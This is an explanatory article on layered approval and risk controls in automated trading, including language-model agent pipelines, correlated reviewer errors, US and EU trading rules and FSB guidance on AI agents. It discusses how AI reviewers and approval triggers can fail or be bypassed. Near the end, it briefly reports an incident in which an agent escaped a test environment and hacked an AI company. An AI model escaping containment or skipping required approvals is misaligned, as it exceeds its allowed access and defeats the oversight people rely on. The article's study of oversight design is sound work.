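# Layered human approval and risk controls in automated trading systems

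## How a trade passes from idea to market, and who can stop it

Automated trading uses computer programs to choose or carry out trades in financial assets. Before a trade reaches the market, it usually has to get past several people or programs, with one doing the research, another making the decision and another checking the risk. A gate is a point on that path where a person or program can refuse the trade. Trading firms built up layers of gates over decades, with human traders in mind. Designers of newer systems have copied those layers, sometimes including the job titles, and filled the roles with language models, the kind of AI behind chatbots such as ChatGPT.

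### One order in a human firm

Suppose an analyst at a fund with $20 million to invest concludes that a company's shares, which trade at $50, are worth more. Analysts don't normally have the authority to trade, so the analyst writes up the case and passes it to a portfolio manager. The manager decides whether to buy and how much, and traders call the second decision sizing. The fund's rules allow at most 3% of its money in any one company, or $600,000. The manager decides on 10,000 shares, which cost $500,000, or 2.5% of the fund.

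The manager enters the order in an order management system, the software that tracks an order from decision to settlement. The system checks the order against the fund's limits and lists of shares the fund may not hold. If the manager had typed 100,000 shares by mistake, the order would have come to $5 million, a quarter of the fund, and the system would have rejected it. A risk officer looks for risks that the limits don't cover. For example, the fund may already own two of the company's main suppliers and could lose on all three at once. For orders above a set value, a firm may also require dual authorisation, in which two people must approve the order, so that one person's mistake or dishonesty is not enough to send it.

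Next, a trader chooses a broker and plans how to buy the 10,000 shares without driving up the price, often by splitting the order into smaller ones. The broker runs its own checks before sending anything to the exchange, as the market access rule requires in the United States. Once the exchange matches the order with sellers, the fund is bound to the purchase. Settlement staff then compare the fund's records with the broker's and make sure that cash and shares change hands. They can no longer refuse the trade, but they may notice that the recorded trade differs from the one that was approved.

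### Separate duties and the three lines of defence

Firms assign trading, risk and settlement to different staff because a trader who also kept the settlement records could book a fictitious sale to hide a loss. *Operational risk* (2026), the current guidance for banks from the Basel Committee, an international group of bank supervisors, calls for separating the duties of business units, support functions and the staff who manage operational risk. Operational risk is the risk of loss from failed processes, people or systems, or from outside events.

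The same guidance sets out three lines of defence for a bank. The first is the business itself, where managers of the trading units identify the risks they run, set up controls and report the risk that remains. The second is an independent risk function, typically helped by compliance, the staff who check that the bank follows the law and its own rules. The risk function forms its own view of the risks and has to produce evidence that it challenged the business. The third is independent assurance, usually internal audit, which examines the work of the other two, including whether the risk function is independent. Separate duties and independent review may be enough at a small bank, but the Basel Committee wants the risk function at a larger one to report separately from the units that take the risks.

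An order does not have to pass all three lines of defence before it reaches the market. In the example, only the risk officer comes from the second line, and the auditors may look at the order months later or never. Practitioners disagree about how much the model prevents. According to *The three lines of defence*, an article on the trade site Risk.net, proponents say it can stop unauthorised trading if a bank implements it properly and people listen to the alarms it raises. Detractors say it has yet to change the risk culture of the front office, where the traders sit. The proponents' condition is a significant one, because an alarm stops nothing until somebody acts on it. Banks also have no single agreed standard to implement. FMSB (2025), a paper by the Financial Markets Standards Board, an industry body, describes published guidance on unauthorised trading as limited and baseline standards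 as uneven across markets and countries.

### What changes when software takes the steps

Automation leaves the sequence much the same but moves people away from individual orders. FMSB's *AI in Trading* (2026), which draws on discussions with practitioners at its member firms, uses the example of a currency dealer that streams buying and selling prices to clients. Programs first take in market data, the dealer's positions and news, and language models turn the news into numerical signals. A second set of models predicts prices, compares the dealer's positions with the risk it is willing to bear, and estimates what a trade will cost. Algorithms then determine how, where and when to trade. Before any trade goes out, automated controls check it against limits on position, size and price.

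Nobody approves individual trades in this arrangement. Human traders supervise the system and can step in, and FMSB wants each market-facing AI agent to have one clear owner of the code and one business owner who oversees its use. If the 10,000-share trade went through this design, one model would score the company and another program would compute the size. The order system would run its checks in a fraction of a second, and an execution algorithm would send small orders to the broker. The risk officer who noticed the two suppliers would not see the order unless somebody had written a rule for that case.

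This account comes from the firms that run such systems, so it is better evidence of how they intend the controls to work than of how often the controls fail. In February 2026, FMSB understood that firms in wholesale markets did not use generative AI in direct trading applications, although language models could already supply signals several steps before an order reaches the market. Published research designs go further and let language models propose the trades.

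They do this with agents, which are language models that a program has connected to tools so that the text they produce can set off actions. For example, the model outputs a request for a share price, the program fetches the price and adds it to the model's text, and the model continues until it outputs an order, which the program sends. A role pipeline runs several language models in sequence and gives each a role from a trading firm. In TradingAgents, a published design of this kind, the analysts, researchers, trader and risk staff are all language models. The "risk officer" may be the same underlying model as the "trader", given different instructions.

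### Fixed controls, model reviewers and human reviewers

A fixed control is a check in ordinary code that can stop a trade, such as a cap on order size. Traders call it a pre-trade control when it acts before an order reaches the market. FMSB lists price collars (bounds on an order's price), maximum order sizes, and position or risk limits, and stresses that these controls sit outside the AI, between the model's output and the market. A size cap applies no matter how an order is justified. But fixed controls test only what their designers thought to measure, so an order for 10,000 shares of the wrong company at a fair price will pass.

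A model reviewer is a language model that checks or approves another model's proposal. It can process the analyst's reasoning as well as the numbers, so it might flag the overlap with the two suppliers without a rule for it. But it may accept a bad argument that is well written, and if it uses the same data as the proposer, or is the same model, it may well miss what the proposer missed. A mistake that several gates miss for a shared reason like this is a common-cause error. FMSB had not observed AI inside the control layer in wholesale markets, and warned that putting it there could create new or greater risks for the financial system.

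A human reviewer is someone who must approve a trade or a change to a trading strategy, or who can refuse it. Reviewers can use knowledge that nobody wrote down and can phone the analyst with questions, but they are slow and lose concentration over time. The Financial Stability Board (FSB), which coordinates the work of national financial authorities, published a draft of *Sound Practices for Responsible Adoption of Artificial Intelligence (AI)* in June 2026 and a final version in October. The draft treats oversight as meaningful only where people have enough ability, authority and incentive to intervene. It also suggests that firms investigate cases where people consistently approve an agent's recommendations without changes, known as rubber-stamping.

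### Advice, vetoes and what exactly gets approved

These reviewers can stop a trade only if their objection holds the order back. If the risk officer's "no" goes into a note that the manager reads and may overrule, the risk officer is giving advice. If the order cannot go out until the risk officer releases it, the risk officer has a binding veto. The currency dealer's system contains both. The models that weigh its positions against its appetite for risk feed their estimates into the algorithms, while the controls at the end can block a trade. Job titles don't reliably show who has a veto, especially in a role pipeline, where a model's "reject" is only text until some code reads it and holds the order back. The system also needs a rule for when nobody answers. Sending the order after ten minutes without an answer is a much weaker control than dropping it.

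Reviewers also differ in what they approve. A fund that makes five purchases a week can have a person review each one. When a dealer changes its prices many times a second, people instead approve the strategy, the limits or the code beforehand, and one approval covers every order that follows. Firms sometimes refuse approval at this level. The FSB describes a large international bank that postponed a new machine-learning model for its trading business and kept the simpler one already in use. In testing, the new model did not consistently outperform the old one, and its training data did not represent the data it would work with later.

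Approving a faulty sizing rule can do more damage than approving one bad order. A bad purchase of 10,000 shares might put $500,000 at risk, but a faulty rule affects every order it sizes until someone notices. Changes to limits carry a similar risk. Traders can't talk their way past a fixed limit, but a person with the right access can change it, and whoever approves a higher cap in effect approves every order that the old cap would have refused and the new one allows.

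### Forms of human oversight

The FSB draft distinguishes several ways for people to oversee AI, four of which matter most for trading. The right-hand column applies these four to the order for 10,000 shares.

| Form of oversight | What the person does | In the example |
|---|---|---|
| Approval of every action ("human-in-the-loop") | Approves each decision before it takes effect | Releases the order |
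| Intervention by exception ("human-on-the-loop") | Steps in periodically, or only where necessary | Sees the order only if the system flags it, say for low confidence |
| Limits set in advance ("human-in-command") | Decides how much freedom the system has and sets its guardrails | Set the 3% cap months ago and never sees the order |
| Kill switch | Halts or constrains the system | Cancels the 4,000 shares not yet bought; the 6,000 already bought stay in the fund |

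Human approval of every action suits cases where accuracy matters more than speed, according to the FSB. When people intervene only by exception, they don't review orders that trigger no alert, so the control depends on how well the system flags problems. A kill switch can shut a system down completely or return control to people in stages.

Firms can combine these forms. For agents that carry out financial transactions, the FSB draft suggests human approval or dual authorisation above a certain value, with a record of what the agent did. CNA's *Global financial watchdog calls for more human oversight of agentic AI* reported in October 2026 that the final version tells firms to set clear, risk-based triggers for when an agent must seek human approval. A trigger based only on the value of each order can miss a large trade split into smaller ones. With a threshold of $100,000, a single order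 of $500,000 would need approval but ten orders of $50,000 would not, so the system has to add up related orders before it applies the threshold.

The FSB also replaced a draft line about treating AI agents as "synthetic employees" with a reminder that agents do not reason like humans and may interpret goals in unexpected ways, CNA reported. Job titles in a role pipeline should therefore be used with care. Approval of an agent may also go out of date. According to the final version, quoted in PYMNTS's *FSB Says Banks Need to Have Company-Wide AI Regulation* (2026), an agent's actions and capabilities can change over time, especially when it gains new tools or receives new prompts. A firm that approved an agent in January and gave it a new data source in March may be running a system that nobody has reviewed.

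### Reading the results of a trading system

Much of the evidence on layered trading systems consists of investment results, often from backtests, which run a system on past market data and record what it would have earned. Backtests are inexpensive and easy to repeat, but their simulated orders don't move real prices, and a language model's training data may include accounts of what happened next.

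Suppose a backtest starts with $100,000 and covers four years, with returns of 10%, 10%, 10% and then −10%. The account grows to $133,100, then falls to $119,790. Its maximum drawdown, the largest fall from a peak to a later low, is 10% based on these year-end figures. The Sharpe ratio is the average return above the risk-free rate (what a safe deposit would have paid), divided by the standard deviation of the returns, which measures how much they vary. The average return is 5% and the standard deviation is 10%, so with a risk-free rate of 2%, the Sharpe ratio is (5 − 2) / 10, or 0.3.

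A simple risk layer could put half of the account in the trading system each year and leave the other half in the bank at 2% interest.

| | Without the layer | With the layer |
|---|---|---|
| Yearly returns | 10%, 10%, 10%, −10% | 6%, 6%, 6%, −4% |
| Final value | $119,790 | $114,338 |
| Maximum drawdown | 10% | 4% |
| Average return | 5% | 3.5% |
| Standard deviation | 10% | 5% |
| Sharpe ratio | 0.3 | 0.3 |

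The layer cut the drawdown by more than half, although it did not distinguish good trades from bad ones and the Sharpe ratio did not change. A smaller drawdown is therefore weak evidence that a reviewer caught any bad trades, since a rule to trade less would have the same effect.

Judging layered approval requires knowing what each added layer catches that the others would miss, and when a person with the right to refuse a trade fails to do so. Answering the first question requires comparing the same system with and without the layer, and ideally with a crude rule in its place. The second question needs experiments with human reviewers and records of actual losses, because backtests of software cannot settle it.

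## Theory: what several approvals in a row can and cannot add

An extra approval step gives a firm another chance to stop a bad trade, but also to refuse a good one. How much it adds depends on how accurate it is, whether it errs on the same trades as the other steps, and whether the people at each step take less care because the others exist.

### When every level must approve

*The Architecture of Economic Systems* (Sah and Stiglitz, 1986) compares two ways of organising fallible people who accept or reject projects. In a hierarchy, a project goes ahead only if every level approves it. In a polyarchy, decision-makers act independently, and any one of them can approve a project that others have rejected. A chain of trading gates is a hierarchy in this sense.

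An earlier version of the paper, Sah and Stiglitz (1985), works through the case of two reviewers. Suppose each approves a given project with probability p, independently of the other. A hierarchy accepts the project with probability p². A polyarchy rejects the project only if both reviewers do, so its probability of acceptance is 1 − (1 − p)², or p(2 − p). The difference is 2p(1 − p), which is also the probability that the reviewers disagree. It is positive for any project a reviewer might approve or reject, so a hierarchy accepts fewer bad projects and fewer good ones, however one defines good and bad.

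The choice between the two therefore depends on the projects that get mixed reviews, which a polyarchy accepts and a hierarchy rejects. A hierarchy does better if those projects lose money on average. If good and bad projects are equally common, and a bad one loses as much as a good one earns, the hierarchy does better when a reviewer is more likely to accept a bad project than to reject a good one. Larger losses on bad projects also favour the hierarchy. This is the main theoretical case for requiring several approvals in a row in trading, where one mistaken order can lose far more than an ordinary order earns.

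*Organizational Structure as a Determinant of Performance* (Csaszar, 2012) reports the first large test of the model, on 153,457 share purchases by 609 mutual funds between late 2004 and early 2007. A purchase counted as bad if the share did worse over the next quarter than the average share the fund chose from. Funds where each manager could buy alone bought about 26 stocks a quarter, compared with 16 at funds where managers had to agree. As the model predicts, the funds that required agreement made fewer bad purchases and missed more good ones. But these effects cancelled out, leaving total error about the same under every structure and no different from picking stocks at random.

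Taken alone, the effect on missed purchases was sizable. Csaszar estimates that reducing an error by about that much would raise a 10% annual return to 11.3%. But the regressions explained at most about 2% of the variation in errors, and the rest came from chance or from factors that Csaszar did not measure. Funds also rarely changed their structure, so Csaszar could compare different funds but not the same fund before and after a change. Still, the result suggests that extra approvals do little for returns when reviewers can barely tell good picks from bad ones. An order with a misplaced decimal point is much easier to recognise, so extra approvals can help more there.

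### Three gates and 10,000 orders

Suppose a firm's systems propose 10,000 orders, of which 100 are bad. Each order has to pass three gates. Each gate stops 80% of the bad orders that reach it and 2% of the good ones, and errors at one gate are independent of errors at the others.

| Gate | Bad orders stopped | Bad orders left | Good orders refused | Good orders refused per bad order stopped |
|---|---|---|---|---|
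| 1 | 80 | 20 | 198 | 2.5 |
| 2 | 16 | 4 | 194 | 12 |
| 3 | 3.2 | 0.8 | 190 | 59 |

Suppose 100 of 10,000 orders are bad, and each of three independent gates stops 80% of the bad orders it sees and refuses 2% of the good ones. On average, 100 × 0.2³ = 0.8 bad orders pass, and the gates refuse 9,900 × (1 − 0.98³), or about 582, good ones. The third gate refuses almost as many good orders as the first but stops only one twenty-fifth as many bad ones. If a good order earns $100 on average, the third gate pays for itself only if a bad order costs more than about $5,900, excluding salaries. In *Committees, Hierarchies and Polyarchies*, Sah and Stiglitz (1988) similarly weigh the gains from more evaluation against its cost to work out the best size for an organisation.

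More stages do not always improve screening, even if their cost is ignored. *Dynamic screening* (2022) gives conditions under which adding one stage makes screening worse, although adding many would probably improve it.

Firms can also mix the two structures. According to *The hybrid confirmation tree* (2026), intermediate forms can achieve combinations of errors that neither a pure hierarchy nor a pure polyarchy can, but they require consulting more people. If two gates examine every order and a third decides only when they disagree, about 10 bad orders pass and the firm loses about 12 good ones. Both numbers are lower than with a single gate, and the third gate examines only 420 orders. But a firm that could be ruined by one bad order may still prefer to give each of three gates a veto.

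### Errors that all the gates share

Now suppose that 10 of the 100 bad orders are based on a wrong figure, such as a company's profit recorded at ten times its real value, and that all three gates read it from the same database. The orders look sensible given that figure, so all 10 pass. The gates also pass 0.8% of the other 90, so about 10.7 bad orders get through in total.

A fourth gate that read the same database would reduce the total only to about 10.1, and would reject another 186 good orders. Having one of the original three gates take the figure from a separate source would help much more. If that gate caught 80% of the ten orders, as it does with other bad orders, about 2.7 bad orders would pass in all.

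Testing the gates one at a time would not reveal the problem. Each gate stops 72 of the 100 bad orders, so each has a failure rate of 28%. Multiplying the three rates predicts that 2.2 bad orders will pass, about a fifth of the true number.

Engineers have the same difficulty with backup systems. Downer (2009), in *When Failure is an Option*, points out that multiplying failure rates is valid only if the parts fail independently. In 1996, the Ariane 5 rocket's guidance computer shut down because its software generated a number too big for it to handle. Control passed to an identical backup, which shut down milliseconds later for the same reason, and the rocket broke up.

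One partial remedy is to design the backups differently. In experiments that Downer cites, differently designed backups were safer than identical ones but less safe than independent ones would have been. Another partial remedy is to give the backups different inputs. For example, navy navigators compare a satellite position with bearings on known landmarks. A false news story could mislead two reviewers that are built on different language models but receive the same news and prices.

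Reviewers' errors can also overlap partly, and Li and Hai (2026) add this case to the Sah and Stiglitz model in *State-dependent error correlations shape voting thresholds in committees of AI agents*. Each reviewer's score for a proposal is √ρ × W + √(1 − ρ) × ε, where W is a random component that all reviewers share, ε is a random component specific to each reviewer, and ρ is the correlation between their scores. A reviewer approves if the score falls below a cut-off.

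Li and Hai prove that when every reviewer must approve, any positive correlation between their errors lets more bad proposals through than multiplying their error rates predicts. As ρ approaches 1, the panel behaves like a single reviewer. With the three gates in the example and a ρ of 0.5, about 5 of the 100 bad orders would pass instead of 0.8. The correlation also lets more good orders through, because the gates refuse many of the same ones. If errors overlap more on bad proposals than on good ones, a unanimous yes can be weaker evidence of quality than a vote with some dissent. This matters when the reviewers are language models, because the 28 that Li and Hai tested often made mistakes on the same cases.

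### How many orders one person can review

A person who spends one minute on each order can review 480 in an eight-hour day without a break. If all 10,000 orders arrive in one day, a single human approval stage needs 21 reviewers, and three in a row need about 61. A firm with one reviewer has to choose which 480 orders that person sees.

The firm could choose which orders to review at random. The sample would contain 4.8 bad orders on average, and a reviewer who catches 80% would stop 3.8 of them, leaving about 96 to pass. Random sampling is still a good way to find out that something is wrong, because the reviewer has about a 98% chance of catching at least one bad order. That would give the firm a reason to examine the system that produced it.

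Alternatively, a threshold could send the 480 largest orders to the reviewer. If mistakes are equally common at every size, this stops no more bad orders than random sampling does, but it protects more money. Nobody reviews the orders below the threshold, however, even if hundreds of them share a fault.

Suppose that, under review by exception, a program flags 80% of the bad orders and 4% of the good ones. The reviewer gets 476 alerts, just few enough to check in a day, and stops 64 bad orders instead of 3.8. No person sees the 20 bad orders that the program misses. If the program flagged 10% of the good orders, the reviewer would get 1,070 alerts and would have to either spend only 27 seconds on each or leave more than half unread.

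The 80% catch rate may also be optimistic for people who rarely see a bad order. *Effects of blinded and nonblinded sequential human redundancy on inspection effort* (Cymek, 2024) describes the low-prevalence effect, in which people searching images, such as baggage scans, miss more targets when targets are rare. Each gate makes bad orders rarer for the next. In the three-gate example, 1 order in 100 is bad at the first gate, about 1 in 490 at the second and about 1 in 2,400 at the third. A third-gate reviewer who checked 480 orders a day would see roughly one bad order a week. Reading a trade proposal differs from searching an image, so the size of the effect in trading is uncertain.

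### Why a cap on each order does not bound the total

A cap on order size limits each order but not the number of orders. If the cap is C, then n orders can add up to n × C. Suppose the $20 million fund from the earlier example capped each order at $600,000 and had no other limit. Forty orders of $500,000 for one company's stock would all pass, and the fund would have put all its money into that company. Faulty software can easily send orders repeatedly, as it did at the broker Knight Capital in 2012.

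The fund therefore needs a limit on aggregate exposure, the total amount it has at risk. Before releasing an order, the system adds the order's value to the existing position and any open orders, and rejects the order if the total is over the limit. With a limit of $600,000 per company, the first order for $500,000 passes and the second does not. Open orders have to count because otherwise the system could compare each of forty orders sent in the same second with a position of zero and pass them all.

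Someone also has to decide which positions each limit adds together. A separate limit for each company would miss the overlap with the two suppliers in the earlier example. If each trading program has its own limit, three programs can together buy up to three times the intended amount of the same share. If the limit applies to the net position, which is bets on rising prices minus bets on falling ones, the total can be zero while the firm has large bets on both sides that may not cancel out in practice.

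Aggregate limits can work even when every reviewer is wrong. If the ten orders based on the faulty profit figure were all for the same company, at $500,000 each, the limit would let only one through. The limit could still fail if the fund's records of its holdings were wrong.

### Whether more checkers take less care

The arithmetic so far assumes that a gate stays equally accurate when the firm adds another. Sah and Stiglitz give a reason other than laziness to doubt this. In an extension of their model, reviewers choose how profitable a project must look before they approve it. They set a lower bar in a hierarchy than in a polyarchy because they know that another level checks the same projects. Once reviewers adjust in this way, a hierarchy no longer necessarily rejects more bad projects than a polyarchy does.

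After the attacks of September 11, 2001, when American nuclear sites were adding guards, the political scientist Scott Sagan warned in *The Problem of Redundancy Problem* (2004) that more guards could make the sites less secure. He described three ways redundancy can make a system less safe. An added part may cause a failure that disables all the others. People may do less because they expect others to do the work, which Sagan calls social shirking. An organisation that feels safer may take more risks, as a trading firm might if it raised its limits because three people now check each order.

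Downer illustrates the danger of added parts with an imaginary aircraft that can fly on one engine. Each engine fails on one flight in ten, and one failure in ten is an explosion that destroys the plane. The chance of disaster is 2.8% with two engines and 3.9% with four, because the extra engines raise the risk of an explosion by more than they lower the risk of losing all power. An added approval can similarly do harm if it delays an urgent sale while the price is falling.

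The effect of shirking depends on how much care each person loses. In one of Sagan's illustrations, a lone guard is 75% effective and each added guard lowers everyone's effectiveness by 15 percentage points, so six guards are useless. Bunn (2004), in *Thinking about How Many Guards Will Do the Job*, replied that a proportional loss is more plausible, since many sites employ large guard forces and evidently expect them to work. Bunn also noted that no public data showed how strong the effect was. The table below applies these assumptions to gates that each stop 80% of bad orders on their own.

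| Number of gates | No loss of care | Each added gate cuts every catch rate by 5% of its value | By 15% of its value | By 15 percentage points |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 20 | 20 | 20 | 20 |
| 2 | 4 | 5.8 | 10.2 | 12.3 |
| 3 | 0.8 | 2.1 | 7.5 | 12.5 |
| 4 | 0.2 | 1.0 | 6.7 | 17.9 |

*Bad orders that pass, out of 100*

A third gate is harmful only in the last column, but even a moderate loss of care removes much of its value. In *How a System Backfires*, Ghaffarzadegan (2008) simulated Sagan's mechanisms and found that shared failures could make added guards counterproductive. Shirking mostly wasted effort, though it also made shared failures worse. Because the simulation was built on Sagan's hypotheses, it can show what they imply but not how often these effects occur.

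Cymek tested the effect on people in two laboratory experiments with about 60 participants each. Participants worked alone or as the first or second member of a team, and searched 320 noisy images for the letter E, which appeared in a tenth of the images. In the first experiment, the second inspector could not see the first one's marks, and neither made less effort than people working alone. Teams found 71% of the targets, compared with 40% for solo inspectors, but also raised more false alarms.

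In the second experiment, the second inspectors saw marks that supposedly came from their partner but were scripted. The marks were highly reliable for the first three quarters of the task and then stopped. The second inspectors searched for significantly less time than the first inspectors. The teams still found more targets than people working alone, so the second check helped even with less effort put into it.

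Defenders of layered approval reply that firms can design against shirking. In the research that Cymek reviews, people make less effort when nobody can identify or evaluate their contribution, when a partner performs well, and when their work duplicates someone else's. A firm can record who approved each order, hide earlier decisions from later reviewers, and give each reviewer a separate question, such as whether the price is right or whether the fund already has too much of the same risk.

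Giving each gate a separate question can let more bad orders through. Suppose each of the three gates looks for a different kind of mistake, catches 80% of that kind and ignores the others. Only one gate can then catch any given bad order, so 20 of the 100 pass, compared with 0.8 if each gate independently caught 80% of all mistakes. Specialised gates can still be worthwhile if they catch mistakes that three general reviewers would all miss. Holding named reviewers accountable may also make them too cautious, if they are blamed for bad trades and nobody notices the good ones they refuse.

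### Predictions that evidence can test

- Adding almost any gate will reduce trading, and often losses too, even if the gate has no judgement. A useful gate should do better than refusing the same number of orders at random. In the example, the three gates refuse about 681 orders, of which 99 are bad, while 681 random refusals would stop only about 7 bad ones.
- Reviewers that share a model or data will miss the same bad orders more often than their separate error rates predict. Giving one of them its own source of data should help more than adding another reviewer of the same kind.
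- People will catch fewer bad orders when those orders are rare, when alerts leave them little time, and when they can see that someone reliable has already approved. Clear personal responsibility should reduce their reliance on earlier approvals.
- Where a firm has several working gates, large losses should come mainly from mistakes that the gates share, or from many acceptable orders that add up. Three independent gates would seldom all miss the same bad order by chance, so a record full of isolated orders that slipped past three careful reviewers would count against this account.

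## What rules require and what firms report

US and EU rules on automated trading require software to block orders that exceed preset limits, and they make people responsible for setting the limits, monitoring the system and fixing its faults. Neither set of rules requires a person to approve each order. International guidance published in 2026 recommends human approval for the riskier actions of AI agents, but it is not binding.

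### The US market access rule

Only brokers and other members can send orders directly to a stock exchange. Before 2010, some brokers let fast-trading clients send orders under the broker's identity without checking them first, which traders called naked access. If a client's program malfunctioned, the broker could owe money for trades it had never seen. The Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which regulates US securities markets, ended the practice with *Risk Management Controls for Brokers or Dealers with Market Access* (2010), which introduced Rule 15c3-5, known as the market access rule.

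The rule covers brokers and dealers that can trade securities directly on an exchange or an alternative trading system (a private venue that matches orders), including those that give customers this access. It does not cover spot currency trading or futures, so it would not apply to the currency dealer described earlier.

*Risk management controls for brokers or dealers with market access* (2011), in the Code of Federal Regulations, requires a broker to set credit or capital thresholds in advance for each customer and for itself. The broker's system must reject any order that would exceed them. The thresholds apply to a customer's combined orders, and brokers add narrower ones by sector or security where appropriate. The SEC expected brokers to count orders when customers enter them, not when the orders execute, because a fast program can build up a large exposure in between.

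Suppose the broker for the $20 million fund sets a threshold of $2 million a day. Four orders of $500,000 would pass, and the broker's software would reject a fifth even if the fund's manager, risk officer and trader had all approved it. But the threshold is meant to protect the broker, which may have to pay for the shares if the fund cannot. The fund could still put all its money into a bad investment over ten days without exceeding the daily threshold.

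The broker's system must also reject orders that look like mistakes. It checks the price and size of orders, individually or over a short period, and looks for duplicates. A maximum order value of $1 million would stop the manager who typed 100,000 shares instead of 10,000, and a price limit would stop an order to buy the $50 share at $500. Accidental duplicates are harder to identify, because an execution algorithm that splits a large order into small ones may send dozens of identical orders on purpose. The broker therefore has to work out how much repetition is normal for each client.

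Other controls enforce the law and the exchange's rules. For example, the system must block orders for securities a customer may not trade, and it must give access only to people and accounts the broker has approved. The broker's surveillance staff must receive reports of completed trades immediately.

All these controls must be under the broker's direct and exclusive control, so a client cannot raise its own limit. SEC staff explained one narrow exception in 2014 guidance. According to JD Supra's *SEC Issues FAQs on Rule 15c3-5 for Broker Dealers with Market Access*, a broker may hand specific regulatory controls to a client by contract only if the client is itself a broker-dealer, is better placed to run them and is not trading for its own account. The financial limits always stay with the broker.

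This arrangement separates the firm that wants to trade from the firm that can refuse. When a broker-dealer trades with its own money, as many high-speed trading firms do, the same company runs the strategy and sets the limits on it, so protection depends on how independent its risk staff are.

At least once a year, the broker must review how well the controls work, and its chief executive must certify that they comply with the rule and that the review took place. According to the *Market Access Rule* guide from FINRA, which supervises US brokers, this certification is based on periodic testing of the controls. Certification gives the chief executive a personal reason to ask whether anyone has tested the controls, but it does not itself stop orders or guarantee compliance. The SEC has penalised several brokers for breaches, including Knight Capital.

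The rule requires "appropriate" thresholds and "reasonably designed" controls but gives no figures, so staff decide what qualifies. A daily threshold of $500 million for the $20 million fund would exist in code but probably never stop an order.

### The EU's rules for trading algorithms

MiFID II, the EU's main law on investment services, leaves the details of algorithmic trading to a technical standard called RTS 6, formally Commission Delegated Regulation (EU) 2017/589. RTS 6 has applied since January 2018 and places duties on the trading firm itself, whereas the US rule places them on the broker.

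Under MiFID II, a firm trades algorithmically if a computer determines details such as whether to place an order, or its timing, price or quantity, with little or no human intervention. The definition does not depend on the technology, so a language model that sets the quantity can fall under it. A system can still fall under the definition when a person approves the finished order, because a companion regulation treats human intervention as limited if software makes decisions at any stage of initiating, generating, routing or executing an order according to predetermined parameters.

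A firm must test an algorithm before deploying or substantially updating it, and a person designated by senior management must authorise it. The tests should establish that the algorithm behaves as intended, does not contribute to disorderly trading, and keeps working when markets are under stress. Firms run these tests away from live trading, then deploy the algorithm cautiously, with preset limits on the number of instruments it trades, the price, value and number of its orders, its positions, and the venues it uses.

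Firms must also record who made each material change and who approved it. Testing is harder with language models. The FSB draft notes that small changes in a prompt can significantly change a model's output, and that there may be no single correct answer to compare the output with. It describes agent testing as an active area of research, because testers have to judge the agent's steps as well as its result.

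RTS 6 requires firms to apply, during trading, price collars, maximum order values and volumes, and limits on the number of messages an algorithm can send. Firms also need a throttle that disables a strategy after a set number of executions, say one hundred, until a designated member of staff turns it back on.

RTS 6 also lets a firm release an order that a pre-trade control has blocked, but only in exceptional circumstances, for a specific trade and on a temporary basis. The risk function must verify the order and a designated person must authorise it. Such an order goes ahead if either the code or the people accept it, so the gates form what Sah and Stiglitz call a polyarchy rather than a hierarchy. An override is useful when the limit is wrong, such as a price collar that is too narrow after a genuine market shock, but dangerous when the people reviewing the order rely on the same wrong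 figure as the system that proposed it.

The trader in charge of an algorithm and risk staff who do not report to that trader must both monitor its trading in real time. Their systems must generate alerts within five seconds of the event. In that time, a faulty program sending 1,000 orders a second, each worth $5,000, could send 5,000 orders worth $25 million. Monitoring therefore cannot replace limits applied before orders are sent.

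RTS 6 also requires the firm to have "kill functionality", the ability to immediately cancel any or all of its unexecuted orders at any or all venues. Staff must be able to identify the algorithm and the trader, desk or client responsible for each order, so that they can stop one faulty program without stopping everything. Compliance staff must either have access to the kill function or be in direct contact with someone who does.

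### Where the two rules put people and code

| | US Rule 15c3-5 | EU RTS 6 |
|---|---|---|
| Code must block | Orders over credit or capital thresholds, orders with abnormal prices or sizes, duplicates, restricted securities | Orders outside price collars, over maximum value or volume, or over the firm's risk limits; excess messages |
| People decide beforehand | Which thresholds are appropriate, and who gets access | Whether to deploy or change an algorithm, and what its limits are |
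| People act during trading | Surveillance staff receive immediate reports of trades | The trader and independent risk staff monitor; staff can cancel open orders |
| People answer for the system each year | The chief executive certifies the controls and the review | Risk staff validate the system and senior management approves their report |

Both rules put the binding veto in code, so they do not depend on a person noticing one bad order among thousands. But neither requires anyone to judge whether a trade is a good investment, so a bad one complies with both if it is fairly priced and within the limits. Limits at one firm can also miss problems that arise between firms. *AI交易的3个顾虑摆在眼前，金融机构何时放权* (2026), the Chinese news site 凤凰网's summary of a *Financial Times* report, describes a Wharton School simulation in which trading programs that repeatedly responded to each other could gradually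 end up manipulating prices without communicating. Each program's orders might pass its own firm's controls.

### What the FSB changed in its guidance on agents

The FSB's guidance comes closer than either trading rule to calling for human approval of individual actions. It applies to all kinds of financial institutions, not just trading firms, and the June draft describes it as a menu of practices, not an international standard. Firms can apply the practices in proportion to their size and the importance of each use of AI. The table compares the June draft with the version published on October 15, 2026.

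| | June draft | October final version |
|---|---|---|
| When an agent needs approval | Firms define actions that need approval, such as high-risk actions or steps outside the agent's original scope | Firms set clear, risk-based triggers |
| Higher-risk uses | Oversight should suit the risk | More intensive human oversight is critical |
| Large transactions | Human approval or dual authorisation above a certain value | Not among the reported changes |
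| Rubber-stamping | Firms investigate consistent approval without modification | Not among the reported changes |
| Agents as "synthetic employees" | Firms adapt staff controls to agents on this basis | Removed; firms should recognise that agents do not reason like humans |

The final version keeps the draft's main principle that the intensity of oversight depends on how important and risky a use is, and on how autonomous, complex and explainable the AI is, according to InfoCom's *Ανθρώπινη έγκριση βάσει κινδύνου προτείνει το FSB για τους AI agents* (2026), from a Greek technology news site. CNA reported that the FSB strengthened its recommendations on agents because of replies to the draft, growing interest among financial firms and the particular risks of agents. CNA also reported that policymakers were concerned about incidents such as one in July, when an OpenAI agent escaped a test environment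 and hacked the AI company Hugging Face.

Risk-based triggers need not depend on a trade's value. The fund in the example could require approval when an agent trades a company for the first time, or when the agent's tools or instructions have changed since the last review. A low confidence score from the agent itself is a weaker trigger, because an agent that misreads a profit figure may still be entirely confident about it.

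The trigger's reliability also depends on which program applies it. If the agent's instructions tell it to ask for approval above $100,000, the trigger works only when the agent follows them. The agent cannot skip the step if separate code holds every order above that amount until a person releases it. The FSB draft suggests a control like the second one, denying agents direct access to payment systems so that a person has to execute the transaction.

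The withdrawn advice about synthetic employees was appealing in practice because firms already know how to limit an employee's authority, record what the employee does and remove access. The draft recommends giving each agent its own identifier and only the permissions it needs, which firms can do without thinking of the agent as an employee. Other staff controls work less well for agents. A trader who has made careful decisions for five years will probably keep making them, but a vendor's model update can change an agent's behavior overnight.

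The draft also advises that people who monitor a system after deployment should not have helped design it, and that firms should reward them for the quality of their decisions. Firms should also look into cases where people often override an agent, because this may mean the agent is pursuing the wrong goal.

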